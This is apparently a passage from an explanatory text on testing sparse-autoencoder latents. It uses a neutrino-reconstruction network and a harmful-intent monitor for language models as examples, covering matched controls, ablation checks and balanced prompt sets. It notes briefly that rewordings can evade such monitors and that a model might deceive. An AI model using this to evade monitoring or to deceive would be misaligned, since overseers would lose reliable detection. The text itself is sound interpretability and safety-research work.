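Researchers usually label latents by their strongest examples, and by that standard 640 and 946 look equally good. After matching, however, 946 is at chance. Comparing bright and dim clean events showed that 640 also responds to brightness, so it was labeled "bright-clean" instead of "clean".

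To test a latent for harmful intent, one could match prompts on violent words, length, topic and language. Passing would rule out only the matched cues. The researchers also repeated the analysis on three more autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point. A counterpart of latent 640 appeared in all three and met every criterion in two. The best latent for noisy events met the criteria only in the original autoencoder, so a name based on a single training run may not hold in another.

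The researchers compared the effect of removing each accepted latent with the effects of removing 20 control latents that fire about as often. The effect had to exceed a fixed minimum and differ from the average control effect by at least two standard deviations. Without such controls, a researcher could mistake general damage from the edit for an effect specific to that latent. Attribution can help shortlist latents for this test, but it doesn't replace it.

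Removing latent 640 increased the network's error in estimating the neutrino's direction by 0.034 degrees, about as much as removing a typical control did (0.024 degrees). Removing all 194 latents that became less active as events got noisier had no noticeable effect either, so the result isn't explained by similar latents compensating for the loss. The researchers then trained a second output on the same activations to predict the size of the direction error. Removing latent 640 raised this predicted error by roughly a third, and removing its counterparts in the other three autoencoders also had clear effects. The latent is therefore a proxy with respect to the direction estimate but part of the mechanism for the error prediction. A safety researcher also has to measure the specific behaviour in question, because a latent that changes how a model talks about deception may not affect whether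 it deceives.

Latent 973 shows why a causal effect isn't enough to establish what a latent represents. Its average activation rises with the brightness of the event, but it is a poor guide to the brightness of any single event. Removing it increased the error in direction by 11 to 15 degrees, but moving its activation either up or down also made the estimates worse. The network therefore depends on this activation staying near its normal value, and doesn't use it as a measure of brightness to find the direction. Passing the causal check shows that an edit of a certain size changes a certain output on the prompts tested, but the latent's name needs separate evidence.

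**Separating the cue from the concept.** Matching relies on exceptions already in the data, and rare concepts may have very few. The last check creates exceptions to test whether the feature still tracks the concept. The neutrino researchers added artificial noise pulses to the simulated events and confirmed that latent 640 became less active. With a language model, one can rewrite harmful requests without violent words, or put violent words into harmless tasks, much as Smith and colleagues did when they asked only for the number of words in a harmful-looking text.

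In the running example, only 40 of the 1,000 prompts contain one feature without the other. Suppose a researcher also builds a balanced set, with 100 prompts for each of the four combinations of intent and vocabulary. The table compares four latents on the two sets.

| The latent fires on | Harmful prompts caught, original set | False alarms, original set | Harmful prompts caught, balanced set | False alarms, balanced set |
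|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Vocabulary | 90% | 3% | 50% | 50% |
| Either one | 100% | 3% | 100% | 50% |
| Intent without vocabulary | 10% | 0% | 50% | 0% |

On the original set, the first three latents all look like good detectors. On the balanced set, the vocabulary latent is no better than chance, and the latent that fires on either feature flags half of the harmless prompts. The last latent, which a composite keeps from firing on most harmful prompts, looks better on the balanced set than on the original one. The balanced set therefore helps show what a latent responds to, but a real monitor's error rates have to be measured on a realistic mix of prompts.

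If a latent passes this check, then its not firing on a prompt is some evidence that the prompt has no harmful intent. A latent that fires on all 100 harmful prompts without violent words probably misses fewer than 3 per cent of such prompts. With the base rate and false alarm rate from the earlier calculation, the probability of harmful intent when the latent does not fire would then be about 0.03 per cent or less. This holds only for rewordings like those in the test, and someone who wants to evade the monitor will look for others.

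The causal check is also worth repeating on the reworded prompts, because it can expose a latent that mixes intent with vocabulary. Suppose the latent's encoder and atom both have the direction c = (m + s)/√2, where m represents intent and s represents vocabulary. On a prompt with both, the latent's activation is 1.41, and removing it subtracts exactly m + s. All the intent disappears, so the model stops refusing, just as it would if the latent represented intent alone. On a politely worded harmful prompt, the activation is 0.71, and removing it subtracts only half of m, along with half of s, which wasn't present. If the latent represented only m, removing it would subtract all the intent in both cases.
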